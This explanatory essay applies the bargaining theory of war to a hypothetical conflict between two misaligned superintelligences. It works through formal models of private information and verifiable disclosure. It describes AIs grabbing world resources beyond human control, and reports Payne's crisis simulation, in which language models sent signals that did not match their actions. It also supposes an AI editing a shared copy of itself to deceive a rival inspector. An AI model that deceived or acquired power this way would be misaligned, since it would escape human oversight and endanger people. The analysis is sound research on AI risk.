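# The bargaining theory of war applied to conflict between superintelligences

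## The bargaining theory of war and the case of two superintelligences

Political scientists developed the bargaining theory of war to explain why rational states sometimes fight even though a settlement would have spared both sides the damage. Since about 2020, a few researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence. It may cover a conflict between two AI systems that are each far more capable than any human and pursue goals their makers did not intend. Humans would have little say in such a conflict but would be living in the middle of it, so it matters a good deal whether the theory predicts war or a settlement.

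### Fearon's puzzle and the bargaining range

The standard statement of the theory is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, which asks why wars recur even though they are costly. Historians often explain a particular war by showing that its leaders expected to gain more than they would lose. Fearon thought this explanation was incomplete. Suppose that two states fight over a province and one of them ends up with two thirds of it. Both would have done better to draw the same border without fighting, however small the war's costs and however much the winner gained. The argument fails only for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Since both sides know beforehand that a war will cost them something, an explanation of the war has to show what kept them from making that deal in advance.

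Several familiar explanations fail this test. One is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could punish an attacker. Kenneth Waltz had argued that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Fearon granted that anarchy leaves states free to fight, but this doesn't explain why they would choose to fight when war harms them. The common claim that a declining state attacks a rising one out of fear of the future is also incomplete, because the rising state would rather make concessions than face an attack while it is still weak. The claim usually omits what stops the rising state from making them.

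The model behind the argument is small. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize, and they can settle the dispute at any point x between 0 and 1, where x is the share that goes to A and 1 − x the share that goes to B. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. These are fixed costs of war, that is, losses of a set size, which the model counts as shares of the prize. For A, going to war is then worth

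p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

and for B it is worth 1 − p − cB. A prefers a settlement to war whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers a settlement whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + cB. Every division between p − cA and p + cB therefore suits both sides better than fighting. This set of divisions is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, exactly the amount that the two sides would waste between them in a war, so as long as fighting costs anything at all there is some deal that both should prefer.

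In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Their alternative is a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30, so both should prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 over war. In the model's notation, p is 0.5, both costs are 0.2, and the bargaining range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

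The probability p determines where the range lies, and the costs determine its width. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9 while the costs stay the same, A will insist on at least 0.7 of the prize. B's expected value from war is now negative (0.1 − 0.2), so B would rather hand over everything than fight. Peace in this model can be very harsh on the weaker side. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, explains this using the disagreement point, which is what a party gets if bargaining fails. Bargaining guarantees a party that much and no more, and where the stronger party can harm the weaker one, a peaceful agreement can leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met.

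Because the costs cA and cB are shares of the prize, they depend on how much the sides care about winning as well as on how much damage they expect. They are high when two states have little to gain from each other, even if the fighting would be light, and the same damage makes them very small when the prize is enormous.

### What the model assumes

Fearon's result assumes that each side is rational and unitary, meaning that it decides as a single agent and whoever decides also bears the costs. This excludes leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while their soldiers bear its costs. Fearon thought such cases very important in practice, but set them aside because war is hardest to explain when both sides are rational and those who choose it bear its costs. The two sides must also recognise that there is some true probability that A would win, though they may disagree about what it is. Even if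 they disagree, rational sides know that a range of deals would be better for both than war, although they may not know where that range lies.

The theory also assumes that neither side is risk-seeking, meaning that each likes a certain half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Without this assumption, a bargaining range is no longer guaranteed. Suppose both players in the $100 example like gambling, so that each values a share x at x², and the costs of war remain 0.2. War is still worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each player, but each now needs a certain share of about 0.55 to match that value. They cannot both get 55% of the prize, so the bargaining range disappears even though war is as wasteful as before. Fearon defended the assumption by arguing that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, and that a leader who kept accepting such gambles could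 expect to lose the state eventually. He allowed that Hitler might be an exception.

The prize must be divisible as well, at least once the sides add payments or concessions on other matters.

If all this holds, a deal exists, and Fearon saw three ways in which rational opponents can still miss it:

- They may have private information: each knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and each has a reason to misrepresent them.
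- They may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it; fear of a rival's growth and the advantage of striking first both work in this way.
- The prize may be indivisible, so that none of the available settlements falls inside the bargaining range.

Fearon accepted indivisibility as logically sound but doubted that it explains many wars, because most disputes have several dimensions and opponents can usually find something to trade.

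### Two misaligned AIs, weeks apart

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task, including strategy and research. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Suppose one developer's AI (the leader) becomes superintelligent some weeks before a rival developer's AI (the laggard), and both are misaligned, with different goals from each other. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing hardware, energy and raw material, so each AI wants a larger share of the world's resources than the other would choose to leave it. These resources are the prize, the leader is side A, x is the leader's share, and p is its chance of winning a war.

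Human authorities are, by assumption, too weak to punish either AI for breaking its word, and there is no third superintelligence to do it. The two AIs are therefore in what Fearon calls anarchy, and his remark that anarchy does not by itself produce war applies to them unchanged. Anarchy matters because the AIs can rely on a promise between them only as far as they can secure it themselves.

The outcome depends largely on what the leader can do in its few weeks alone. If it can shut down the rival project, or get far enough ahead that p is close to 1, there is little to bargain over, and the laggard can hope at best for terms close to surrender. If turning intelligence into power takes longer than that (factories and weapons, for instance, take time to build), the two meet as near-equals, each able to do the other serious damage.

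Recent model releases suggest how close the leading developers are. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the scores into an Intelligence Index, reported on 17 July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was within three. It had published its evaluation of Fable 5 on 9 June, so the nearest rival came within a point in less than six weeks. On 9 September it found OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, level with Claude Fable 5.1, at about 40% of the cost per task. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on a version of the index with revised sampling, in which Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.AI and Google ranked after the top two developers. By mid-November OpenAI had replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which entered the index in second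 place.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that decisions inside companies now shift the competitive balance over weeks and months rather than years, and he expected the pace to quicken. A gap of some weeks between the first two superintelligences is therefore a reasonable assumption, at least if the present pattern lasts.

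Public releases are only a rough guide to that gap, though, partly because developers hold models back. The article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that outside evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Fable 5's public score also partly reflects an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which it fell back on for roughly 8% of the index's tasks. The index combines tests of economically useful work, and two models that tie on office tasks might differ greatly in their ability to fight. A lead of a few weeks could also mean much more in a period when AIs carry out most of the research that improves them, since the leader would spend those weeks getting further ahead.

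### From states to AIs

Fearon himself has not extended the theory to superintelligences. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he discusses states that possess advanced AI and argues that it is unlikely to free any state from vulnerability to nuclear attack. He wrote that he had no considered views on artificial entities that threaten security through their own agency.

Researchers on AI risk applied the theory to AIs. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists Fearon's three explanations as a starting point for studying how powerful AI systems might fail to cooperate. It also describes abilities that could change the strategic situation. AIs may be able to make credible commitments that people cannot, rewrite themselves or build successors, and model one another much more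 closely than governments do. These abilities could directly affect secrecy and broken promises, so it is an open question whether the usual causes of war would still apply to superintelligences.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) treat conflict between AIs more fully in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities or better. They start from another form of Fearon's puzzle. If AIs end up in a conflict, either there was no outcome that all of them preferred to fighting, or they were capable enough to fight but not capable enough to reach the outcome they preferred. Some people expect the second possibility to vanish as AIs improve, a view the political scientist Allan Dafoe named the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis".

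Clifton and colleagues agree with it in part. They argue that some conflicts would not occur between AIs that could disclose their private information and make credible commitments. But adopting the tools to do this may be risky early in a contest among several rising AIs, and computational limits may restrict how well the tools work. They also add causes of conflict that neither disclosure nor commitment removes on its own. The sides may fail to coordinate on one of many possible deals, or they may have goals that favour conflict, such as spite. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) illustrates the same doubt by observing that adults can often stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, revised in July 2026, also starts from the idea that AIs might bargain using commitments unavailable to humans.

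In their 2022 work, Clifton and colleagues use "conflict" to mean conflict that is costly "by our lights", that is, for humans. They note that such a conflict would usually be costly for the AIs fighting it too, but need not be. In Fearon's model, only the fighters' own losses count. If a war between the leader and the laggard destroyed a city, the loss would enter cA or cB only if one of them had a use for the city or the people in it. The size of the bargaining range therefore does not measure how much people stand to lose.

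In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the theory to humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power, and argues that war between them is unusually likely. Unlike Fearon, he uses a proportional cost of war, d, which is the fraction of the whole prize that fighting destroys. If side A has an even chance of winning and the war destroys 20% of the prize, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to A. The bargaining range then has width d, and it does not narrow as the prize grows.

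Goldstein leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than people. People do not bargain with the ants whose hills they step on, and the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens. Mohseni puts the same idea into a formal model. As an AI becomes more capable, any given amount of damage that humans can inflict becomes a smaller fraction of what the AI can produce. This argument depends on the gap between the two sides, not on how capable they both are, so it need not exclude two superintelligences of nearly equal strength. They can still hurt each other badly, so their losses from fighting need not shrink as an AI's losses do in a war against humans. The theory may even fit them better than it fits the opponents Goldstein had in mind, provided that a lead of weeks has not made one dramatically stronger than the other.

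The causes of war that Goldstein identifies do not all apply equally well to two superintelligences. One is a shift in power, which in his case happens as AIs gain on humanity through more data and computing power, sudden jumps in ability, and perhaps self-improvement. With two superintelligences, both sides are growing more powerful, and it is not obvious which is gaining on the other.

Another of Goldstein's causes, the lack of focal points, largely disappears when both sides are AIs. Focal points are natural stopping places that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, and Goldstein observes that they keep wars between states limited. He argues that humans and AIs lack them, since an AI may have no cities, territory or civilians of its own that humans could spare in return. Two AIs, however, both depend on data centres, chips and electricity,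 and either can answer an attack on these in kind, so a tacit rule against attacking them is conceivable. This symmetry does not help human civilians, because neither AI has a population it needs to protect, and Goldstein notes that data centres may stand inside human cities.

The model's assumptions also need a second look. A superintelligence presumably makes fewer mistakes than a cabinet, and it may be closer to a single decision-maker than any state is. But Clifton warned that AI systems produced by opaque training may follow a jumble of rules of thumb that no simple set of preferences captures. The assumption that neither side seeks risk looks even weaker. Fearon could justify it by leaders' ordinary wish to keep what they have, but Clifton and colleagues list risk-seeking, along with spite, among the goals an AI might pick up in training without anyone intending it. If an AI's training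 has already gone wrong in other ways, there is no strong reason to rule out risk-seeking.

The difficulty of judging who would win carries over most fully to a conflict between two superintelligences. Some of Goldstein's reasons for expecting disagreement about this apply only when one side is human: AIs and humans have different weaknesses, AIs decide far faster, and many people may refuse to believe that they could have to bargain with an AI. The other reasons still apply, because there is no accepted way to convert a test score into a chance of victory, the weapons would be new, and no superintelligence will have fought another before.

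## Hidden strength and hidden willingness to fight

Two superintelligences would find it hard to judge which of them would win a war, but this does not by itself make war likely. If both had the same evidence, they should reach the same estimate, and even a poor estimate lets them find a deal if both hold it. The danger comes from private information that one side hides or cannot get the other to believe.

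### Why ignorance alone does not cause war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Such a disagreement can remove the bargaining range. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r. A will insist on at least p − cA and B on at least r − cB, and both demands can be met only if p + r − 1 is no greater than cA + cB. In the $100 example, two players who are each certain of victory both value war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much.

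Fearon objected that rational opponents should not keep disagreeing about their odds of winning. He followed the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event will assign it the same probability. If the two sides disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. Each also knows that its own estimate leaves out whatever the other side is hiding. They could pool what they know, agree on the odds and find a deal. The same holds for willingness to fight, since A could ask B which demands it would go to war over. The theory therefore has to explain why A doesn't ask, or doesn't believe the answer.

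Each side wants a good deal as well as peace, which gives it reasons to misrepresent its strength and resolve. A side that exaggerates either may win concessions. A side that is stronger than it looks may prefer to hide this, because an opponent who knew would prepare for it. These incentives make honest statements worthless too. Fearon showed this in a model where side B can announce anything it likes, without penalty, before side A makes its demand. If some announcement led A to demand less, B would make it even if it had no intention of fighting. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand it would have made without one (provided it does not pick its demands at random), so the risk of war stays the same.

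A signal of strength or willingness to fight is informative only if a weaker or less determined side would have too much to lose by sending it. States send such signals by building weapons, mobilising troops or signing alliances, and leaders do it by making public promises that would lose them support at home if broken. Some of these signals work because they create a real risk of war, so trying to reduce the uncertainty can cause a war. Public promises are probably useless as signals for a misaligned AI, because it has no voters to punish it for backing down.

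Fearon's example of hidden strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. These estimated chances of winning added up to nearly 1.5, so a bargaining range could exist only if the combined costs of war were at least about half the value of the stakes. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's troops, and if Japan had revealed its plan for winning, the plan might no longer have worked.

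Some military secrets are easier to share. Lindsey (2015) points out in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal credibly what they can do without giving up much. In 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria to win a negotiation. The treaty was still as useful to Germany after the Russians had read it, whereas a plan for a surprise attack would be less useful once revealed.

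### When the cost of war is secret

A simple model shows how often private information can cause war. A demands a share x of the prize, and B can only accept or fight. Both sides know A's chance of winning, p, and A's cost of fighting, cA, but only B knows its own cost, cB. A knows only that cB is equally likely to be any value between 0 and k.

B gets 1 − x if it accepts and 1 − p − cB if it fights, so it fights whenever cB is less than x − p. Let y stand for x − p, the amount by which A's demand exceeds its chance of winning. The probability of war is then y/k, and A's expected share is

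(y/k)(p − cA) + (1 − y/k)(p + y) = p + y − (y/k)(y + cA)

If A sets y at zero, B always accepts and A gets p. A higher demand brings A more whenever B accepts it, but it also makes war more likely. The best balance is where the slope of the expression, 1 − (2y + cA)/k, equals zero. This gives y = (k − cA)/2, so A demands p + (k − cA)/2 and the probability of war is

(k − cA)/2k = (1 − cA/k)/2

With k = 0.2 and cA = 0.1, war breaks out 25% of the time. If p is 0.5, A demands 0.55 when it could have had 0.5 for certain. It gets 0.55 three times in four and otherwise fights a war worth 0.4 to it, for an average of 0.5125. A rational side therefore accepts a 25% risk of war for an average gain of just over 1% of the prize. A bargaining range exists in each of these wars, but A does not know where it ends.

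If cA is at least k, A makes the safe demand and there is no war. As cA approaches zero, the probability of war rises towards one half. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, discusses a similar example and concludes that war and peace are equally likely. In the model above, this is true only when war costs A almost nothing. In Gartzke's example, war costs A $20 out of $100. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything up to $50, the formula gives a 30% chance of war.

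Gartzke's main point does not depend on that figure. Rational opponents adjust their demands to everything they know about each other, so whatever finally leads them to war must be something that at least one of them could not foresee. An outside observer who knows no more than they do cannot foresee it either. If this is right, people watching two superintelligences bargain could perhaps tell that war was possible, but not whether a particular negotiation would fail.

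### When strength is secret

Now suppose both sides know both costs, but only B knows how strong it is. As far as A can tell, its chance of winning, p, is equally likely to lie anywhere between m − w and m + w. A low p means B is strong.

B fights whenever p is less than x − cB. A's safe demand is therefore m − w + cB, which even the strongest possible B would accept. If A demands an extra amount s on top of this, B fights when p falls in the lowest part of the band, of width s. The probability of this is s/2w, and A's average chance of winning those wars is only m − w + s/2. A's expected share is

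(s/2w)(m − w + s/2 − cA) + (1 − s/2w)(m − w + cB + s)

which simplifies to

m − w + cB + s − (s/2w)(s/2 + cA + cB)

The slope is 1 − (s + cA + cB)/2w, which equals zero at s = 2w − (cA + cB). The probability of war is therefore

1 − (cA + cB)/2w

Suppose A makes a demand that B can accept or reject by going to war. B knows A's chance of winning, but A knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the value of what they dispute, B would always accept a demand for 0.4. A does better by demanding 0.6, which gets it 0.45 on average but leads to war half the time. If the two sides' combined cost of war were at least 0.4, the width of the range, A's best choice would be the demand B always accepts, and there would be no war.

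As the costs of war fall to zero, the probability of war rises to one half if B's cost is secret, but to certainty if B's strength is secret. When B's cost is secret, a higher demand leads opponents with higher costs to fight, so A gains less and less from demanding more. When B's strength is secret, each additional war wastes the same amount, cA + cB, however much A demands. This matters for superintelligences because the prize may be so large that the fixed cost of war is a tiny share of it.

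### How much depends on the single final offer

Both formulas assume that A makes one final demand and B cannot make a counteroffer, and other rules can give different results. Leventoğlu (2011) recalls in *Crisis Bargaining without Mediation* that the political scientist Robert Powell found the same gamble in a model where the sides take turns making offers. Leventoğlu and Tarar changed only when Powell's players could start fighting, and found that the players could settle peacefully.

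Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, found that whatever the rules of bargaining, uncertainty about the other side's costs may be fairly harmless, while uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. If only costs are secret, the sides can divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, so that A gets p, its chance of winning, and B gets 1 − p. Both prefer this to war whatever their costs are.

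If B's strength is secret, the two sides have no agreed value of p, A's chance of winning, on which to base a division. A procedure that always ended in peace would have to give B the same share whether it was strong or weak, because otherwise a weak B would pretend to be strong. Suppose A's chance of winning is m on average and m − w against the strongest possible B, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB. The strongest B accepts only if A's share is at most m − w + cB. A knows only its average chance, so it accepts only if its share is at least m − cA. Both conditions can hold only if the total cost of war, cA + cB, is at least w. When the total is less than w, no procedure guarantees peace unless B can prove its strength. When it is between w and 2w, a peaceful procedure exists, but A does better by making a final demand and risking war.

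A might also be able to choose the bargaining procedure. Leventoğlu studied a powerful side that can impose any form of bargaining. If the other side has the private information, the powerful side chooses something equivalent to a single final offer, so the assumption of a single final offer may fit a leader that can dictate how the talks proceed.

The result changes when the powerful side's own strength is secret. That side has no doubts about its opponent, but it may fight to show that it is not bluffing. In Leventoğlu's model, the powerful side is either strong or weak. If its opponent initially thinks it is unlikely to be strong, a strong side goes to war with a probability equal to the gap between its chances of winning if strong and if weak, divided by the sum of that gap and the total cost of war. With a gap of 0.4 and a total cost of 0.2, it fights two times in three. The threat is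 convincing because a weak side would not run this risk to pass as strong. A leader that had made a breakthrough in secret could be in this position.

### What two superintelligences could hide

Much of an AI's strength would be hard to see from outside. An opponent might count the leader's data centres and estimate their electricity use without learning how efficient its algorithms are, and a better algorithm can get much more out of the same chips. Either AI could run copies of itself on rented or stolen hardware. An AI's best weapons might be ones no human has thought of. The laggard might even hide the fact that it has become superintelligent, so the leader would badly underrate its opponent when making its demand.

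Many of these secrets, like Japan's war plan and unlike Bismarck's treaty, would lose much of their value if revealed. If the laggard has found a flaw in the software that runs the leader's factories, it cannot demonstrate the flaw without giving the leader a chance to repair it. Mutual inspection raises the question of whether two AIs could check each other's claims without revealing such secrets.

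An AI's willingness to fight may be as hard to judge as its strength, since it depends on what the AI wants and how much it minds losing hardware or time. If even the developer does not know what goals its AI picked up in training, a rival has little evidence of them. An AI that cares a great deal about its losses also has a strong incentive to deny it.

The two AIs might create secrets even if they started with none. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) modelled two states that have no private information at first but invest in arms before they bargain. Each state had an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much it had built, even though this risked war. A leader and a laggard that both spend their first weeks building up would face a similar choice.

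An opponent's refusal to back down is evidence of its strength, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which such a refusal led leaders to lower their estimate of their own chances. He thought this might mean that limits on human reasoning explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. Superintelligences should be better at drawing such inferences, which would help them agree on who is stronger. But if they treat a refusal to back down as evidence of strength, a weak AI has a reason to refuse.

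### Which of Goldstein's reasons survive

Goldstein's reasons that depend on differences between humans and machines largely stop applying when both sides are AIs. The difficulty of turning test scores into a chance of victory remains, but in a different form. A superintelligence could presumably design far better tests than people can, but it could run them fully only on itself. Each side would then know its own abilities well and its rival's badly, which is worse for bargaining than if both were equally ignorant. Similarly, a superintelligence might be able to read the inner workings of neural networks, which Goldstein points out humans cannot do, but it would first need a copy of its rival's network.

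The odds are harder for both sides to estimate because superintelligences have never fought each other, the fighting might take new forms, and AI systems tend to behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. An AI may not know how it would itself behave in the first such war. But Goldstein concedes that both sides can face the same uncertainty about who would win, in which case they may still agree on the odds. These difficulties alone should not stop rational opponents from reaching a deal.

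He explains disagreement partly by the idea that humans and AIs analyse evidence differently. That difference could be smaller between two AIs from rival developers, since they may have learned from much the same data by similar methods. They could still disagree, because Harsanyi's argument works only if both sides start from the same beliefs before they see any evidence, and separate training does not guarantee this.

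Goldstein's remaining reason, bluffing, applies fully to superintelligences. He argues that a bluff is more effective when the other side knows little to begin with, and two superintelligences that had never fought would have no record to check each other's boasts against.

### Crisis simulations with current models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how existing AIs behave in conflicts of this kind by having three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both players moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged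 from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled on 72–75% of turns, and Gemini on 50%. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, and in another 13% of cases it did less than it had threatened. It went further than it had signalled 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% at high levels. In Fearon's terms, Claude concealed its willingness to fight more often than it exaggerated it.

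The models predicted each other's actions fairly well on average but made some large mistakes. Payne scored actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. When the models underestimated an opponent, their average error was 135 to 179 points.

Deadlines produced the worst errors. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained. It lost all its games against other models when there was no time limit, but won 75% of its games when there was a deadline. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

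Payne also built in a form of private information. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident. These accidents happened in 86% of the games. Some models tried to exploit them. GPT-5.2, for example, reasoned after one accident that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

These results show that language models will mislead an opponent in a game that allows it, and that they misread each other. They are very weak evidence about whether superintelligences would go to war. Twenty-one games are too few for firm statistics, as Payne acknowledges, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. The models were also playing characters in a setting modelled on the Cold War, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne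 replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions, which suggests that the instructions did not fully determine their behaviour.

The game also differs from the bargaining model in relevant ways. It scored territory, which one side could gain only at the other's expense, so the players had little to gain from a settlement. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, but this is hard to interpret because the rules rewarded concessions so poorly. According to Payne's description, neither player saw the other's signal until both had moved, so a false signal could shape a reputation but could not deceive anyone on the same turn. The models' comments also suggest that they knew a good deal about each other's arsenals. They lacked reliable knowledge of each other's intentions, which a player could announce but not prove.

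## Mutual inspection as a remedy for secrecy

Governments, like the players in Payne's simulation, can seldom prove their intentions to a rival. But an AI is a computer program, which a rival could copy and study. Two superintelligences might therefore be able to make verifiable disclosures, which reveal information in a form the other side can check.

### Exchanging copies

In the simplest version, each AI gives the other a copy of itself to examine. But a complete copy contains everything the AI knows, including its war plans. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) suggests that both AIs instead place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report back only what each side has agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box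 deletes everything inside it.

Suppose again that the laggard has found a flaw in the software that runs the leader's factories. Inside the box, the laggard's copy could show the flaw to the leader's copy, which knows the factories well enough to estimate the damage. The two copies would then report only p, the leader's chance of winning. The leader might learn that p is 0.3 when it had believed 0.6, without learning why. But it would then know that it had overlooked something, and it could start looking for what it had missed.

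*NDAI Agreements* (2025) models a similar scheme for trade secrets. An inventor who shows an invention to a buyer risks having it stolen, but a buyer will not pay for something unseen. In the model, both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that outsiders cannot read. The agents examine the invention there and release it only if there is a deal. The scheme tolerates a fair amount of error by the agents. An inventor and a buyer can both rely on a chip made by a third company, but two superintelligences would each have to wonder whether the other had tampered with it.

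### Why silence can give a weak side away

A strong side that can prove its strength may need little persuading to do so. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. They assumed that the informed side can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, customers assume that anything a salesman leaves out about his product is unfavourable.

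In the earlier example, B knows A's chance of winning, p, while A knows only that p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose A will settle for a share equal to its best estimate of p. If B never offers proof, A assumes the average, 0.5, and B gets half. B can therefore do better by proving its strength whenever p is below 0.5. But if B always does so, A can infer from B's silence that p is between 0.5 and 0.7. A's estimate then rises to 0.6 and a silent B gets only 0.4, so B now gains from proof whenever p is below 0.6. The same reasoning repeats until B gains from offering proof at every value of p except 0.7, where B is weakest. Economists call this unravelling. It leaves A fully informed, and the two sides can settle.

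Unravelling works only if B gains by proving its strength. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, point out that this condition often fails when the side receiving the evidence then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A buyer who proves how much she would pay for something will be charged that amount. The same happens to B if A makes a single final demand and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Once A knows p, it demands p + 0.1, which leaves B with exactly what it would expect from a war and gives A everything saved by avoiding one.

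Peace is still possible in this example if B proves its strength whenever p is below 0.5 and otherwise stays silent. A can then demand 0.6 from a silent B without risking a refusal, and the chance of war falls from one half to zero. But a strong B gets no more from proving its strength than from fighting, so it would prefer war if disclosure harmed it even slightly.

Ali and colleagues note that unravelling may fail if the other side is unsure whether any evidence exists. A laggard might say nothing only because it has not yet worked out how to prove anything.

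### When proof exposes a weakness

DiGiovanni and Clifton show how the harm a side would suffer from disclosure can be enough to cause a war, using an example adapted from the political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. B is either strong or weak, and A does not know which. B also has a weak point in one of two places. A can attack either place by surprise, whether or not there is a war, but it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it will not guess. If B lets inspectors in to measure its strength, they will also see where the weak point is.

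Suppose A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. A's chance of winning is 0.3 if B is strong and 0.7 if B is weak. Either kind of B would accept a demand for 0.4 of the prize, but only a weak B would accept a demand for 0.8. If A thinks the probability that B is strong is less than two thirds, it does better on average by demanding 0.8. A strong B then fights and expects 0.6. If it let inspectors in first, A would reduce its demand to 0.4, which also leaves B with 0.6, but A would then attack a weak point that the inspection had revealed. If B lost 0.05 in that attack, it would end up with 0.55. A strong B therefore prefers to keep its secret and fight, even though the war wastes 0.2 of the prize.

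According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), something like this happened in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which was responsible both for concealing weapons programmes and for keeping him alive. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Like Milgrom's customers, senior American officials took the refusals as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, in this case weapons. They were wrong because Iraq had another reason to keep inspectors out.

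### Disclosure on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that B reveal its secrets only if A has bound itself not to exploit them. In their model, each player has some private information, called its type, and all players choose a "device" at the same time. A device is a binding rule that reads the other players' devices and then determines what its owner discloses and does. For example, B's device could open B's defences to inspection only if A's device rules out attacking the weak point and limits A's demand.

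They prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium of this game exactly when it is feasible and gives each player enough to make holding out pointless. For B, the second condition is

xB(t) ≥ max over a of E[uB(t, a, τ)]

Here t is B's type, xB(t) is what B expects from the deal, a is any action B could take instead, and τ is a punishment that A can inflict without knowing B's secrets or revealing its own. E is the average over whatever B does not know about A. The same punishment must work against every type of B, and a matching condition applies to A.

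To reach such an outcome, both players choose a device that discloses everything and carries out the deal if the other player has chosen the matching device. Otherwise, the device discloses nothing to the other player and punishes that player. Neither player can gain by switching to another device. In the example above, A and a strong B could then agree on any share for A between 0.2 and 0.4, and A would not exploit the weak point.

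This removes the obstacle that Fey and Ramsay identified. Once A can verify B's strength, a weak B cannot pass as strong, so B's share can depend on how strong it is. The economist Françoise Forges earlier studied conditional commitments without verifiable disclosure, and her result still required deals in which nobody would gain by lying.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Disclosures cannot be false, the devices must be readable and binding, and both players must start with the same beliefs about which types are likely and trust a shared source of randomness. Even then, the theorem shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. War can also be an equilibrium of the same game, and the proof does not show that the players will choose the efficient one. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard and say that neither present AI systems nor human institutions can meet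 it.

They do show how ordinary programs could come close. Their program simulates the other program to check whether it would disclose its information and keep to the deal. A device that cooperates only with an exact match would instead reject a partner whose code differed by a single line. Two programs that simulated each other might never finish, so with a small probability ε, each one discloses and cooperates without checking. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

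### What a copy cannot prove

Showing that a copy is genuine is much harder. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent would have to show that the code it has shared really controls its behaviour. An AI that meant to cheat could first edit the copy, perhaps deleting its memory of a weapons factory, so that the copy would sincerely report that no such factory existed. The rival could insist on making its own copy directly from a running machine, but an unedited version of the AI might be running on other machines that the rival didn't know about.

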